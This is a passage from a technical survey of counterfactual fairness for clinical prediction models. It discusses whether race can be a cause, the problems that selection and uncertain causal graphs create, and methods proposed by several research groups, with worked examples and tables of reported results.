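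The rule would then exclude neighbourhood directly, and blood sugar because it is a descendant of neighbourhood, so the developer could use about the same variables. But the developer would no longer have a clear account of what counterfactual fairness guarantees. "The same patient with another race" would have to mean a patient with a different neighbourhood and perhaps a different family history, and it is not obvious how much could change before we were describing someone else.

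This applies less to physical sex characteristics, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish from sex as a social status. Haemoglobin levels depend largely on the physical characteristics, so a constructivist can accept that hormones affect haemoglobin while rejecting a causal arrow from sex to choice of career.

Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that counterfactual fairness may be compatible with only one theory of race. Sceptics deny that races exist, so a counterfactual has no race to change. Constructivists understand race through social hierarchy, which we cannot simply switch for one person. That leaves the view that races are biological kinds, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated.

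Constructionism about race may have been dismissed too quickly. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* argues that on many constructionist views we can coherently ask what would have happened if a person's race had been different. If race depends on how a society classifies people, that society could have classified the same person differently.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a person can belong to a category without having all its usual features, like a Catholic who never goes to Mass. Counterfactual fairness concerns one patient at a time, and changing one patient's race need not change what race means to everyone else. The modularity argument is therefore stronger against counterfactuals about whole societies, such as what admissions would look like if men and women chose the same subjects.

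### Which counterpart

Even if it makes sense to ask what would be different had a patient been of another race, the question may not have a single answer. *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019) gives the example of Jamal, a Black student with a 3.7 grade-point average at a mostly Black high school, and Greg, his hypothetical White counterpart. Greg might have the same grades at the same school, a 3.9 at that school after adjusting for its racial gap in grades, or a 3.82 at a mostly White school nearby after adjusting for the national gap. The data do not determine which version of Greg is the right comparison.

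The same problem arises for the patient with a blood sugar of 130. Suppose White patients average 3 points lower at the patient's clinic and 7 points lower nationally. The patient's White counterpart would have a reading of 127 based on the clinic average and 123 based on the national one, and would have diabetes only in the first case. If the counterpart were instead identical to the patient in everything but race, the reading would still be 130.

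Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, argue against comparing a person with a counterpart who differs only in race or sex. They distinguish this from changing race or sex along with everything it affects. In their example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Their causal model includes the effect of gender on both, so her male counterpart has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. They argue that critics of counterfactuals have overlooked this second kind of comparison, and note that counterfactual fairness uses it.

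That rules out the reading of 130 if race affects blood sugar, but leaves both 127 and 123 possible. A structural equation would give one answer, but someone would have to choose the equation.

The choice matters for Level 3, which subtracts the effect of race from each variable. It matters less for the non-descendant rule, which depends only on whether the reading would have changed. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* makes a similar distinction, arguing that it would be very strange to deny that race and sex can be causes in a general sense, but that more care is needed before claiming, for example, that a group would have had a 20% lower risk of a disease had its members been of another race.

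A developer might also prefer to withhold judgement on whether race is a cause, a position that *Causal Agnosticism about Race* defends. In practice, this would probably mean leaving out blood sugar, along with any other variable that may or may not be a descendant of race.

### Separating race into elements

Another response, which Sen and Wasow (2016) argue for in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, is to divide race into elements and study those instead of treating it as one variable. Researchers can experiment with some elements, including the racial cues that people respond to. Other elements might include neighbourhood, skin tone, dialect or ancestry. A lottery for places in subsidised housing, for instance, could show whether neighbourhood affects blood sugar without changing anyone's race.

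Separating race into its elements also responds to one of the problems that Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, list with treating race as a cause. People have a race from birth, so nearly everything else we measure about them comes after the treatment. For the same reason, the non-descendant rule leaves almost no usable variables in health records. Most single elements of race have fewer descendants than race as a whole.

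The list of usable variables then depends on which elements the developer protects. If the developer protects only skin tone, blood sugar can be used unless skin tone affects it through how other people treat the patient. If the developer protects neighbourhood, blood sugar cannot be used. Protecting every element excludes the same long list of descendants as the shorthand reading.

A developer could defend a shorter list by arguing that only some elements lead to unfairness. That would be a moral judgement, and the more elements the developer left out, the less the result would resemble fairness with respect to race.

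### Modelling racism instead of race

Some researchers would replace race with exposure to racism. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* notes that a causal effect seems easier to conceive if race stands for discrimination or structural inequality, although the meaning of discrimination remains ambiguous. In *Race as a Cause* (2026), the philosopher James Woodward recommends studying specific racialised mechanisms in the economy and society. He agrees with the constructivists that claims about the effects of race often involve unclear counterfactuals and violate modularity, but he defends causal analysis as central to reducing racial inequality.

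VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the Causal Interpretations of Race in Regressions*, show how a regression might be interpreted causally without supposing that anyone's race changes. Under certain conditions, a regression that adjusts for socioeconomic status early in life estimates how much of a racial gap would remain if that status had the same distribution in every group. For example, it could estimate how much of the gap in blood sugar between Black and White people would remain if they had grown up equally well off.

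If the protected attribute is exposure to segregation or poverty, blood sugar is still a likely descendant, so a model could not use it. But a model could predict from race alone and follow the rule, because a child's racial classification usually precedes their exposure to racism and so is not a descendant of it. Ancestral closure, which also protects the causes of a protected attribute, would prevent this, but it would again require treating race as a cause.

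Hospitals rarely record how much racism a patient has experienced, so researchers often use race as a proxy for it. *Racism Counterfactuals in Health Research* warns that some may assume this substitution solves the earlier problems with race counterfactuals. It does not obviously solve them, because the variable in the data is still race.

### Backtracking counterfactuals

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) change earlier conditions rather than the protected attribute. Loftus also helped propose counterfactual fairness.

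The earlier blood test example, X = 2A + U, shows the difference between ordinary and backtracking counterfactuals. For the patient with A = 1 and U = 3, the ordinary counterfactual sets A to 0 and gives a result of 3. The backtracking counterfactual keeps A at 1, supposes that the result was 3, and infers that U would have been 1. All the equations stay in force, so backtracking does not need modularity.

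Bynum and colleagues use this to compare people's opportunities. For example, an employer might hire everyone in the majority group but only qualified people in the minority. A majority applicant could then get the job with or without qualifications, while a minority applicant would have only one way to get it. Under one of their criteria, the circumstances in which a person could have received each decision must have the same distribution as in the population as a whole. The developer chooses which of the circumstances that people could change count as opportunities.

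Bynum and colleagues tested the criterion on simulated job applicants, with age as the protected attribute. When two qualifications were balanced across age groups, a model could use any of the changeable variables and meet the criterion. When circumstances related to age affected one of the qualifications, every model failed, including one that made random predictions. A predictor cannot change how qualifications are distributed, so they conclude that fairness would require changing whatever caused the imbalance.

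If the developer decided the imbalance was acceptable and no longer counted that qualification as an opportunity, a model could pass by avoiding both the qualification and the circumstances behind it. Similarly, in the law school data, none of four models, including a random one and a Level 3 model, passed when LSAT scores were among the opportunities.

If the same pattern held in a hospital, blood sugar would be no easier to use. If the hospital counted blood sugar as an opportunity and it differed between racial groups, probably no model would pass, including one that ignored blood sugar. If the hospital did not count it as an opportunity, a model would probably have to avoid using it to pass.

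The idea of opportunity also suits hiring better than medicine. A job applicant can reasonably ask what would have earned them an offer, but few patients would want higher blood sugar to qualify for a diabetes programme.

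## What observational records can reveal about the causal graph

If race can be a cause, a developer who wants to follow the non-descendant rule has to find out which variables race influences. Background knowledge settles a few cases, such as date of birth. For the rest, the developer can examine the records. These show which variables are associated, but several causal models usually fit the same associations.

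### Why one dataset fits several counterfactuals

Suppose 30% of people in one racial group (group 0) and 40% in another (group 1) have high blood sugar, and that the gap is entirely an effect of race. Each person is one of four types, depending on whether their blood sugar would be high in both groups, only in group 0, only in group 1, or in neither. The table shows three invented worlds with different mixes of these types.

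| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in either group | 30% | 12% | 0% |
| High only in group 1 | 10% | 28% | 40% |
| High only in group 0 | 0% | 18% | 30% |
| High in neither group | 60% | 42% | 30% |
| **Recorded rate in group 0** | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| **Recorded rate in group 1** | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| **People whose result depends on race** | 10% | 46% | 70% |

All three worlds produce the same records. Even assigning race at random in an experiment would not reveal which world is the real one, because each person would still have only one race. The worlds differ in what would have happened to a given individual. If someone in group 0 with high blood sugar had belonged to group 1, their blood sugar would certainly still be high in world 1, would have a 40% chance of being high in world 2, and would be normal in world 3.

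A model that assigns a higher risk to anyone with high blood sugar would therefore treat 10% of people differently because of race in world 1 and 70% in world 3. Silva encourages work on methods that report the range of answers consistent with the data instead of a single answer, but here that range is too wide to be much help.

The non-descendant rule avoids the problem in this example because blood sugar is a descendant of race in all three worlds. The rule is harder to apply when the groups look alike. If 30% of both groups had high blood sugar, race might affect nobody's blood sugar, or it might raise it in some people and lower it in just as many others. Blood sugar would be a descendant of race only in the second case, but the records would look the same in both.

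Researchers usually assume "faithfulness", which rules out exact cancellation between effects, because such cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) note in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that many people doubt this assumption in biology and policy, where one effect may exist to offset another. For example, when blood sugar rises, the body releases insulin to lower it.

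### How selection distorts the records

The example above also assumed that the groups were comparable, which statisticians call ignorability. It means that if the people in group 0 had belonged to group 1, their records would have had the same distribution as those of the people actually in group 1. In a randomised trial, chance assignment makes this true.

Fawkes and colleagues show that most causal models in fairness research also assume ignorability, often implicitly. Ignorability follows from two standard assumptions: that the background variables are independent of each other, and that the protected attribute shares no cause with any other variable.

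In the law school study, ignorability with respect to sex would mean that every man who applied would also have gone to college, taken the LSAT and applied if he had been born female. It would also mean that, in that case, these men's grades would have looked like those of the women who did apply. This is hard to believe if some women were discouraged from a career in law, especially for the 1950s.

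Hospitals have the same problem. Imagine a city with 10,000 people in each of two racial groups. Half of each group is under 50, so race and age are unrelated. Younger people in group 1 have poor access to primary care and are hospitalized more often.

| | Residents | Admission rate | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, under 50 | 5,000 | 2% | 100 |
| Group 0, 50 and over | 5,000 | 10% | 500 |
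| Group 1, under 50 | 5,000 | 6% | 300 |
| Group 1, 50 and over | 5,000 | 12% | 600 |

Among admitted patients, 83% of group 0 and 67% of group 1 are 50 or over. A model that uses only age is still fair, but an analyst who has only the hospital's records sees an association between race and age and cannot tell that it came from admission.

Selection is a bigger problem for methods that calculate counterfactuals. If race causes the higher admission rate, at least 200 of the 300 younger patients from group 1 would have stayed out of hospital had they belonged to group 0, because only 100 of the 5,000 would have been admitted. Those patients would have no hospital record in the counterfactual, but a model trained on admitted patients would give them records like those of the patients in group 0.

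Fawkes and colleagues prove that selection is harmless only if changing the protected attribute would multiply everyone's chance of selection by the same factor. If group 1's admission rates had been 4% and 20%, double those of group 0, then 83% of group 1's patients would also have been 50 or over. There is no particular reason to expect hospital admissions to be proportional in this way.

They also derive a test that can show that no model with the standard assumptions has the right counterfactuals, and apply it to the Adult dataset, a common benchmark for predicting income with 48,842 American census records. The dataset includes only people with paid work, so women are underrepresented. The standard assumptions can hold only if no woman's chance of inclusion, given her record, exceeds about 48%. But every woman in the census who met the entry rules was certain to be included, so the assumptions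 fail for this dataset.

Hospital data would often fail this test too. If men are underrepresented among a hospital's patients, the limit for men is below 100%, but a man whose record shows an operation at that hospital is certain to be in its data. Passing the test would not show that the assumptions are right.

Fawkes and colleagues do not extend these results about sex to race, because race is tied to family circumstances from birth and they doubt that ignorability holds for race even in the whole population.

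The same paper gives an example of how the standard assumptions can lead to unfair predictions. Suppose a disability halves the time a person can study. Someone who applies to law school despite it is probably exceptional, but the standard model gives them the counterfactual record of an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor would still rank this person at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same grades, as long as the disability never improves grades in the model. That is true, but the ranking gives the applicant credit only for their grades and not for managing to apply, which many people with the disability could not do.

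### Partly known graphs

Records can still rule out some graphs. Causal discovery algorithms do this by looking for variables that become unrelated once a third variable is held constant. Suppose that race and cholesterol are correlated overall but unrelated among people who live in the same neighbourhood. Three graphs fit this pattern:

- race → neighbourhood → cholesterol
- race ← neighbourhood ← cholesterol
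- race ← neighbourhood → cholesterol

Cholesterol is a descendant of race only in the graph at the top. The pattern rules out a graph in which race and cholesterol both influence neighbourhood, because race and cholesterol would then be unrelated overall.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* extends this reasoning to larger graphs. A variable is a definite descendant of the protected attribute if it is a descendant in every graph that fits the data and the developer's background knowledge. If it is a descendant in none of them, it is a definite non-descendant. Otherwise it is a possible descendant, like cholesterol here. If we also assume that nothing in the data causes race, only the top graph remains, and cholesterol becomes a definite descendant. The paper proves that this assumption always leaves no possible descendants, so the developer can follow the non-descendant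 rule as if they knew the full graph.

The researchers tested two versions of the rule on simulated data. A strict version used only definite non-descendants, and a relaxed version also used possible descendants. For each size of graph, they generated 100 random graphs with twice as many arrows as variables and picked the protected attribute and the outcome at random. The table gives their results for the smallest and largest graphs. Unfairness is the average change in a person's prediction when the protected attribute changes, and error is measured as root mean squared error.

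| Inputs to the model | Unfairness, 10 variables | Error, 10 variables | Unfairness, 40 variables | Error, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.095 | 0.600 |
| All except the protected attribute | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.075 | 0.601 |
| Relaxed rule | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0.009 | 0.755 |
| Non-descendants in the true graph | 0 | 1.065 | 0 | 0.766 |
| Strict rule | 0 | 1.137 | 0 | 0.800 |

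The non-descendant rule itself caused most of the loss of accuracy. With 10 variables, following the rule with the true graph raised the error from 0.621 to 1.065, and not knowing the graph added only another 0.072. Errors were largest in the about 10% of graphs where nearly every variable was a descendant of the protected attribute. Health records are probably closer to these graphs than to the average random graph.

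The main simulations also favored the method, because the researchers derived the partly known graph from the true one instead of estimating it from data. They did estimate a graph for the 395 Portuguese mathematics students whom Kim and Kim also studied. Given the assumption that nothing causes sex, the algorithm identified study time, going out, weekday drinking and weekend drinking as descendants of sex. Dropping sex and these four variables raised the error only slightly, from 3.49 to 3.51.

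Kim and Kim excluded ten variables besides gender from the same data, and their error doubled. The studies are not directly comparable, because Kim and Kim used earlier grades to predict the final one, whereas *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* used the average of all three as the outcome. Still, a developer using one graph would have kept variables, such as absences, that the other excluded.

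The method assumes that there is no selection and that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones. In the hospital example, the algorithm would therefore wrongly label age a definite descendant of race. It would find that race and age are related among patients, and if nothing is allowed to cause race, the only arrow it can draw between them runs from race to age. The developer could forbid that arrow, but only because they already know that race does not affect when people are born.

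### Allowing for several models at once

A developer who cannot settle on one causal model might look for a predictor that is fair under all the plausible ones. In *When Worlds Collide* (2017), Russell, Kusner and colleagues point out that requiring exact fairness under many models quickly leaves only a constant prediction.

In the blood test example from earlier sections, changing a patient's race under the equation X = 2A + U does not affect how far their result is above or below their group's average. Under the alternative, X = 2A + (1 − 2A)U, changing race turns a result above the average into one equally far below it, and vice versa. A predictor that is fair under both equations can use only the distance from the average, not the direction, so it must give the same risk to patients whose results are equally far above and below it. If we also allow models in which changing race could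 turn any result into any other, no informative predictor is fair under all of them.

Russell and colleagues therefore settle for approximate fairness. Their method minimises prediction error plus a penalty for each candidate model. For a person with record x and attribute a, the penalty is

max{0, |f(x, a) − f(x′, a′)| − ε},

where f is the predictor, x′ is the record that the candidate model gives the person under attribute a′, and ε is the largest change in the prediction that the developer will tolerate. If a model gives a range of possible records, the change may exceed ε with a probability of at most δ. The developer increases the weight on the penalties until the predictor meets this standard. Causal models are needed only during training, so the finished predictor can be used like any other.

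Averaging the fair predictors from different causal models might produce a predictor that is seriously unfair under every one of them.

They tried the method on the law school data with two models, similar to Levels 2 and 3, and required the standard to hold for 95% of students under both. As they lowered ε, the error rose from that of an unfair model towards that of a constant guess. They also predicted reoffending among people in Broward County, Florida, using two graphs that differed in whether a person's charge and criminal history directly affected the commercial risk score COMPAS. Even with strict settings, their classifiers clearly outperformed a constant guess.

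A reviewer for NIPS, the conference where the paper appeared, objected that the method still needs a finite list of candidate causal models and that the paper does not explain where to get one. The criticism is fair and matters for health records, because a predictor that is fair under two wrong models may still be unfair under the right one.

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) generate the list of candidate causal graphs from the data. They resample the dataset, usually 100 times, and run a causal discovery algorithm on each sample. They then collect all the graphs consistent with the results, fit equations to each one, and count how many of a classifier's predictions flip when the protected attribute changes.

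The first analysis used 1,000 simulated records with a protected attribute A and two other variables, X₁ and X₂. The table shows how often a negative prediction from a logistic regression became positive when A changed from 0 to 1.

| What the researchers told the algorithm | Predictions that flipped | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
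| A does not directly affect X₁ | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |
| A does not directly affect X₂ | 18.4% | 0% to 59.2% |

Every row used the same data and classifier, but the audit's result is either severe unfairness or almost none, depending on a single assumption. The intervals are fairly narrow in both cases.

Valério and colleagues then studied 6,150 defendants from the Broward County data. Without background knowledge, they found 1,061 possible graphs. Requiring race, age and sex to come before all other variables, with no arrows among the three, cut this to 352. Under these graphs, changing a White defendant's race to Black turned 28.8% (95% interval 28.8% to 28.8%) of one classifier's predictions of no reoffending into predictions of reoffending.

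The interval covers only disagreement among the graphs, so the result is less certain than it looks. The method assumes no hidden variables and no selection, and it fits linear equations in which each person's background factors stay the same when their race changes. As the three worlds with different blood sugar types showed, the choice of equation can matter a great deal even when the graph is certain.

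Another option is to aim for a weaker criterion than counterfactual fairness. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses interventional fairness, which requires the overall distribution of predictions to stay the same if everyone's protected attribute were set to a different value. Its method works with a partly known graph of clusters of variables. On three standard datasets, including Adult, the method had the best average accuracy and fairness of those compared, apart from two reference models. But interventional fairness does not protect individuals. If race raised blood sugar in some people and lowered it in just as many others, a model that used blood sugar could satisfy the criterion even though many people's predictions would change if their race were different.

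### Testing decisions with hidden causes

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) examines whether past decisions were fair in a case where women's lower overall admission rate disappeared when applicants were compared within departments. If nothing unrecorded affects both an applicant's choice of department and their chance of admission, an auditor can test whether sex and admission are related within departments. A clear relation would show that sex directly affected decisions. Finding none would not prove that sex had no direct effect, because direct effects could cancel out.

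The statistician William Kruskal objected to the original analysis because a hidden factor, such as the state an applicant lived in, might affect both department and admission. Bhadane and colleagues show that a weaker test is still possible. If sex has no direct effect on admission, each applicant would get the same answer from a given department whatever their sex. The share of all female applicants who applied there and were accepted, plus the share of all male applicants who applied there and were rejected, therefore cannot exceed 1. The same is true with the sexes swapped.

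The six largest departments passed in all one million simulated draws. Bhadane and colleagues conclude that fairness in this case is "undecidable", because discrimination could also produce data that pass.

The test is very weak. If fewer than half of the applicants of each sex apply to a department, its total stays below 1 even if it accepts every man and rejects every woman. The same difficulty arises in testing whether sex affects treatment within each of a hospital's clinics, because the severity of a patient's illness may affect both which clinic they attend and how doctors treat them.

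### The dispute over demographic parity

Demographic parity is much easier to check than counterfactual fairness, since it requires only the predictions and each person's group. If the two were basically equivalent, as Rosenblatt and Witter argue, we could test a model for counterfactual fairness without knowing the causal graph.

Their proof that parity leads to counterfactual fairness starts with any predictor whose output, U, has the same distribution in every group. It treats U as the person's background variable and uses it as the prediction. Changing race does not change U, so the prediction is counterfactually fair. They call this causal model trivial and claim only that we can always construct such a model for a given predictor.

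Silva objects that a number calculated from a person's record does not become a background variable just because it is called one. If the person's race had been different, the record and the number might have been different.

Silva's counterexample uses two bell curves. Let X₀ and X₁ be the blood test results that the same patient would have in group 0 and in group 1. Their means are μ₀ and μ₁, their standard deviations are σ₀ and σ₁, and the correlation between them is ρ. The predictor standardises each patient's actual result within their own group:

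Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A.

The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. If a patient whose prediction is 2 had belonged to the other group, their prediction would have come from a normal distribution with mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ².

| Correlation ρ | Average counterfactual prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
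| −1 | −2 | 0 |

The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1. Estimating ρ would require seeing the same patients' results in both groups, which is impossible. The equation X = 2A + U implicitly sets ρ to 1, while the alternative equation sets it to −1.

Silva is right about this part of the dispute. One can always construct a causal model in which a predictor that satisfies demographic parity is counterfactually fair, but whether it is fair to a patient depends on what would have happened under the true model.

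Rosenblatt and Witter also suggest using parity to rule out counterfactual fairness, on the grounds that a predictor without parity cannot be counterfactually fair. This works only if background variables are independent of the protected attribute, and selection breaks that independence. In the hospital example, the test would wrongly reject a model that uses only age. A parity test therefore can neither establish nor rule out counterfactual fairness in a clinical model.

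A proof by Fawkes and colleagues provides a better practical argument for parity. If a developer fits the standard kind of causal model to selected data and builds a fair predictor from it, the predictor will have parity in that data even if the model is wrong. In that case, parity may be all the developer gets, and there are simpler ways to achieve it.

Rosenblatt and Witter tried two of these on the law school data. Both adjust students' scores so that every group has the same distribution, without changing the order of students within a group. Their errors were 0.919 and 0.921, slightly lower than Level 2's. Level 2 also satisfied parity, while Level 3 was more accurate but did not.

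### When a group measure is enough

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch look for situations in which counterfactual fairness coincides with a measure that can be checked using data. They find that the matching measure depends on how bias entered the data.

| Source of bias | Clinical example | Equivalent measure |
|---|---|---|
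| The attribute affects whether the outcome is recorded, but not the outcome itself | Doctors miss a disease more often in one group | Demographic parity |
| The attribute and the outcome affect who is in the data | Wealthier people and people with the disease are more likely to have laboratory tests | Equalized odds |
| The attribute and the predictors affect who is in the data | Race and symptoms affect who attends a clinic | Calibration |

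They checked this by adding a simulated protected attribute to the Adult data and introducing each kind of bias in turn. In each case, the counterfactually fair predictor had a gap of at most 0.004 on the expected measure and gaps of 0.08 to 0.82 on the other two.

The equivalences hold only if the protected attribute shares no cause with the other variables and its association with the outcome is "purely spurious", a condition that the heart-disease graph does not meet. They also require faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. They therefore do not contradict Silva's example, where the standardised predictor achieves parity because subtracting the group average exactly cancels the average effect of race on the test result.

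Anthis and Veitch suggest using existing group-fairness tools to achieve counterfactual fairness. But a tool that enforces parity by adjusting for race creates the kind of cancellation that their theorem excludes, so the model it produces may satisfy parity without being counterfactually fair.

Hospital data are also unlikely to fit just one row of the table. Doctors may miss a disease more often in one group, and race, symptoms and the disease itself may all affect who gets tested.

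## Methods that keep the downstream variables

A developer who assumes a causal model can keep the descendants of race. Levels 2 and 3 use them to infer a person's background variables. Several newer methods also construct the record that the same person would have had in another group, and use it alongside the actual record.

### Combining two versions of a person

The method of Zuo and colleagues has three steps.

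1. Infer the person's U from their record, using the causal model.
2. Use the same U to generate the record they would have had in each other group.
3. Combine the actual and generated records with a symmetric function, which gives the same result whatever the order of its inputs. Train a predictor on this result together with U.

The average is a symmetric function. In the blood test example, X = 2A + U, the patient with A = 1 has a result of 5 and would have had a result of 3 with A = 0, so the average is 4. If the patient had belonged to the other group, the real result would have been 3 and the counterfactual one 5, but the average would still have been 4. A predictor that uses only the average therefore gives the same answer whichever group the patient belongs to.

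*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) averages the predictions instead of the records, and weights each prediction by the share of patients in its group. Suppose a patient belongs to a group that makes up 25% of patients, and an ordinary model predicts a risk of 20% from the patient's actual record and 12% from the counterfactual one. The fair prediction is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 12% = 14%. If the patient had belonged to the other group, the 12% would have come from the actual record and the 20% from the counterfactual one, but each would have kept its weight, so the result would still be 14%.

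This works only if each weight is assigned to a group. If the developer instead always gave the actual record a weight of 0.7, the patient's prediction would be 17.6% in one world and 14.4% in the other.

Zhou and colleagues prove that their average is the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor if the ordinary model is as accurate as possible. The proof also assumes that U is independent of the protected attribute and that a person's record and group together determine U exactly. Each record then has exactly one counterpart in the other group, which is the exception to Theorem 2 described earlier.

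Under these assumptions, the fair prediction is the average outcome among everyone with the same U, whatever their group. A flexible enough model trained on U alone would make the same prediction. Averaging may be easier to do well in practice, but it does not give a fair model any information beyond U.

### What perfect fairness costs

The same paper calculates how much accuracy any perfectly fair predictor must give up. Let p be one group's share of the population, and let D be the difference that the protected attribute makes to the expected outcome of people with a given U. The mean squared error rises by at least

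p(1 − p) × (the average of D²).

This matches the earlier examples. In the red car example, race has no effect on accidents, so D is 0 and fairness adds no prediction error. In the university example, A is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and shifts success by 2 points, so fairness adds an error of 0.25 × 4 = 1.

The formula does not show who bears the cost. In the example with a 14% risk, the patient's prediction falls by 6 points, while a member of the larger group with the same U sees theirs rise by only 2. If the patient's group made up 5% of the population, the fair prediction would be 12.4%, almost what a member of the larger group would have received from the ordinary model. If the ordinary model was right about the 20%, the method underestimates risk most for the smallest groups, whose members may then miss a test or treatment. (If the smaller group had the lower risk, its members would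 be overtreated instead.)

### Tests on census and law school data

Zuo and colleagues tested their method on the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute. They used neural networks to estimate the causal model under two graphs. The table compares four predictors of whether a person earns more than $50,000. "Change" is the average change in a person's prediction when their sex changes, according to the estimated model.

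| Predictor | Accuracy, first graph | Change, first graph | Accuracy, second graph | Change, second graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables, no fairness constraint | 81.4% | 0.234 | 81.7% | 0.229 |
| Penalty for differences between versions | 78.8% | 0.087 | 79.1% | 0.082 |
| Symmetric function | 79.5% | 0.013 | 79.3% | 0.016 |
| Non-descendants only | 76.0% | 0 | 78.6% | 0 |

Keeping the descendants improved accuracy by 3.5 points under one graph but by less than a point under the other. The results were weaker on the law school data, where the method lowered the average change under one graph by only a fifth, from 0.134 to 0.108. Under the theorem, the change should be zero. It probably isn't because the networks summarise a student's record imperfectly. Generating a student's counterfactual record and then converting it back does not quite return the original, so the two averages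 differ.

Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, compared several methods on the same law school data, treating race as the protected attribute and the counterfactuals as correct. An ordinary linear model had a mean squared error of 0.758. A model trained only on the background variables (0.829), Zuo and colleagues' method (0.827) and Zhou and colleagues' method (0.828) had nearly equal errors, as the theory predicts.

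In a simulated regression task, the two combining methods had errors of about 0.83, compared with 1.11 for the model trained on background variables. All the predictors were linear but the simulated relationships were not, which could explain why the background variables alone were harder to use. The ordinary model had an error of 0.377, less than half that of any fair model.

### Adjusting the output of a finished model

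Guldogan and colleagues' method leaves the prediction unchanged and makes the range around it fair. It builds on conformal prediction, which turns a single prediction into a set of plausible values that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual procedure keeps the candidate values within a threshold distance of the prediction and sets that threshold using data left out of the model's training.

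The fair version measures the distance from a candidate value to each of a person's two predictions and averages the distances. If a patient's predictions are 5 and 3, a candidate value of 6 is 1 away from the first and 3 away from the second, so the average is 2. Swapping the predictions does not change the average, so the patient gets the same range in both worlds.

On the law school data, ordinary ranges were 2.85 wide on average, and a student's actual and counterfactual ranges shared about 60% of their combined span. The fair ranges were the same in both cases and slightly wider, at 3.11. But the single predicted value still changed by 0.72 on average when race changed. The method would therefore help little in a hospital that acts on a single risk score.

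Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, adjust predictions using ranks. They rank each person's prediction among those for people in the same group with the same value of the background variable. The fair prediction is the average of the predictions at that rank in every group, weighted by group size. Suppose a 20% risk puts a patient at the 80th percentile in their group, and the 80th percentile in the other group is 12%. With the group sizes used above, the fair prediction is again 14%.

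This method allows for chance influences on the record besides the background variable, such as a distracting neighbour in the example of a student's homework. It draws these influences afresh for both the actual and the counterfactual world instead of holding them fixed. The criterion therefore compares two distributions, so the prediction a particular person receives may still differ from the one they would have received in another group. If the actual record were held fixed, the criterion could require the same prediction for everyone with the same background, by the averaging argument behind Theorem 2.

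The method also needs a lot of data, because it has to estimate ranks separately for each group and each range of the background variable. The guaranteed upper limit on unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of records, so halving it takes about eight times as many records.

### Removing the attribute's trace from the data

Another approach changes the data before training. Chen and Zhu (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Through Transforming Data Orthogonal to Bias*, compress the recorded variables into a smaller number of combinations. They then subtract from each combination the multiple of the protected attribute that best predicts it. The remainder is uncorrelated with the attribute, and a developer can train any kind of model on it. For the blood test, the remainder is X − 2A, apart from a constant.

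The procedure can handle several protected attributes at once, including continuous ones such as income. This would suit a hospital that wanted to protect several elements of race or social position together.

Chen and Zhu prove that the resulting predictions are counterfactually fair if the protected attributes and the other variables jointly follow a normal distribution. Uncorrelated variables are independent under this assumption. They then take independence as evidence that the attribute does not influence the transformed data, which does not follow, as the example of X − 2A showed under the alternative equation for the blood test. A yes-or-no attribute, such as recorded sex in most databases, also cannot be normally distributed, although Chen and Zhu report that the method works well on such data.

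Chen and Zhu's results are mixed. On the Broward County data, their method reduced the average change in predictions when race was changed from 0.227 to 0.006, but AUROC fell from 0.721 to 0.676. Kusner and colleagues' FairLearning algorithm was about as fair, with a change of 0.005, and had a higher AUROC, 0.693. On the Adult data, Chen and Zhu's method had the higher AUROC, 0.781 compared with 0.768, but was less fair. When the protected attribute was continuous (the share of an ethnic group in a community's population), an earlier method that penalises unfairness during training had a similar error and was far fairer than theirs.

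### Pretraining on synthetic causal models

All of these methods need someone to supply or estimate a causal model. Robertson and colleagues try to avoid this with FairPFN, a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) trained to make predictions from tables of data.

The transformer was trained on data from about 1.5 million random causal models, each with a binary protected attribute. Each model produced a dataset in which the attribute influenced the other variables. The outcomes were then recalculated after removing the arrows leaving the attribute. The transformer received the biased data and learned to predict the recalculated outcomes. To use it on a new dataset, the developer only has to indicate which column is the protected attribute.

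In effect, FairPFN averages over many possible causal explanations of a dataset and gives more weight to those that fit it well. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about the graph, but it still relies on causal assumptions, which enter through the choice of random models to generate for training. Where the data cannot distinguish between two equations, as with the blood test, the method's output depends on how common each kind was in training.

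Robertson and colleagues also assume that nothing causes the protected attribute or is otherwise correlated with it at the outset. Hospital data often violate this assumption, for instance when admission makes race and age correlated.

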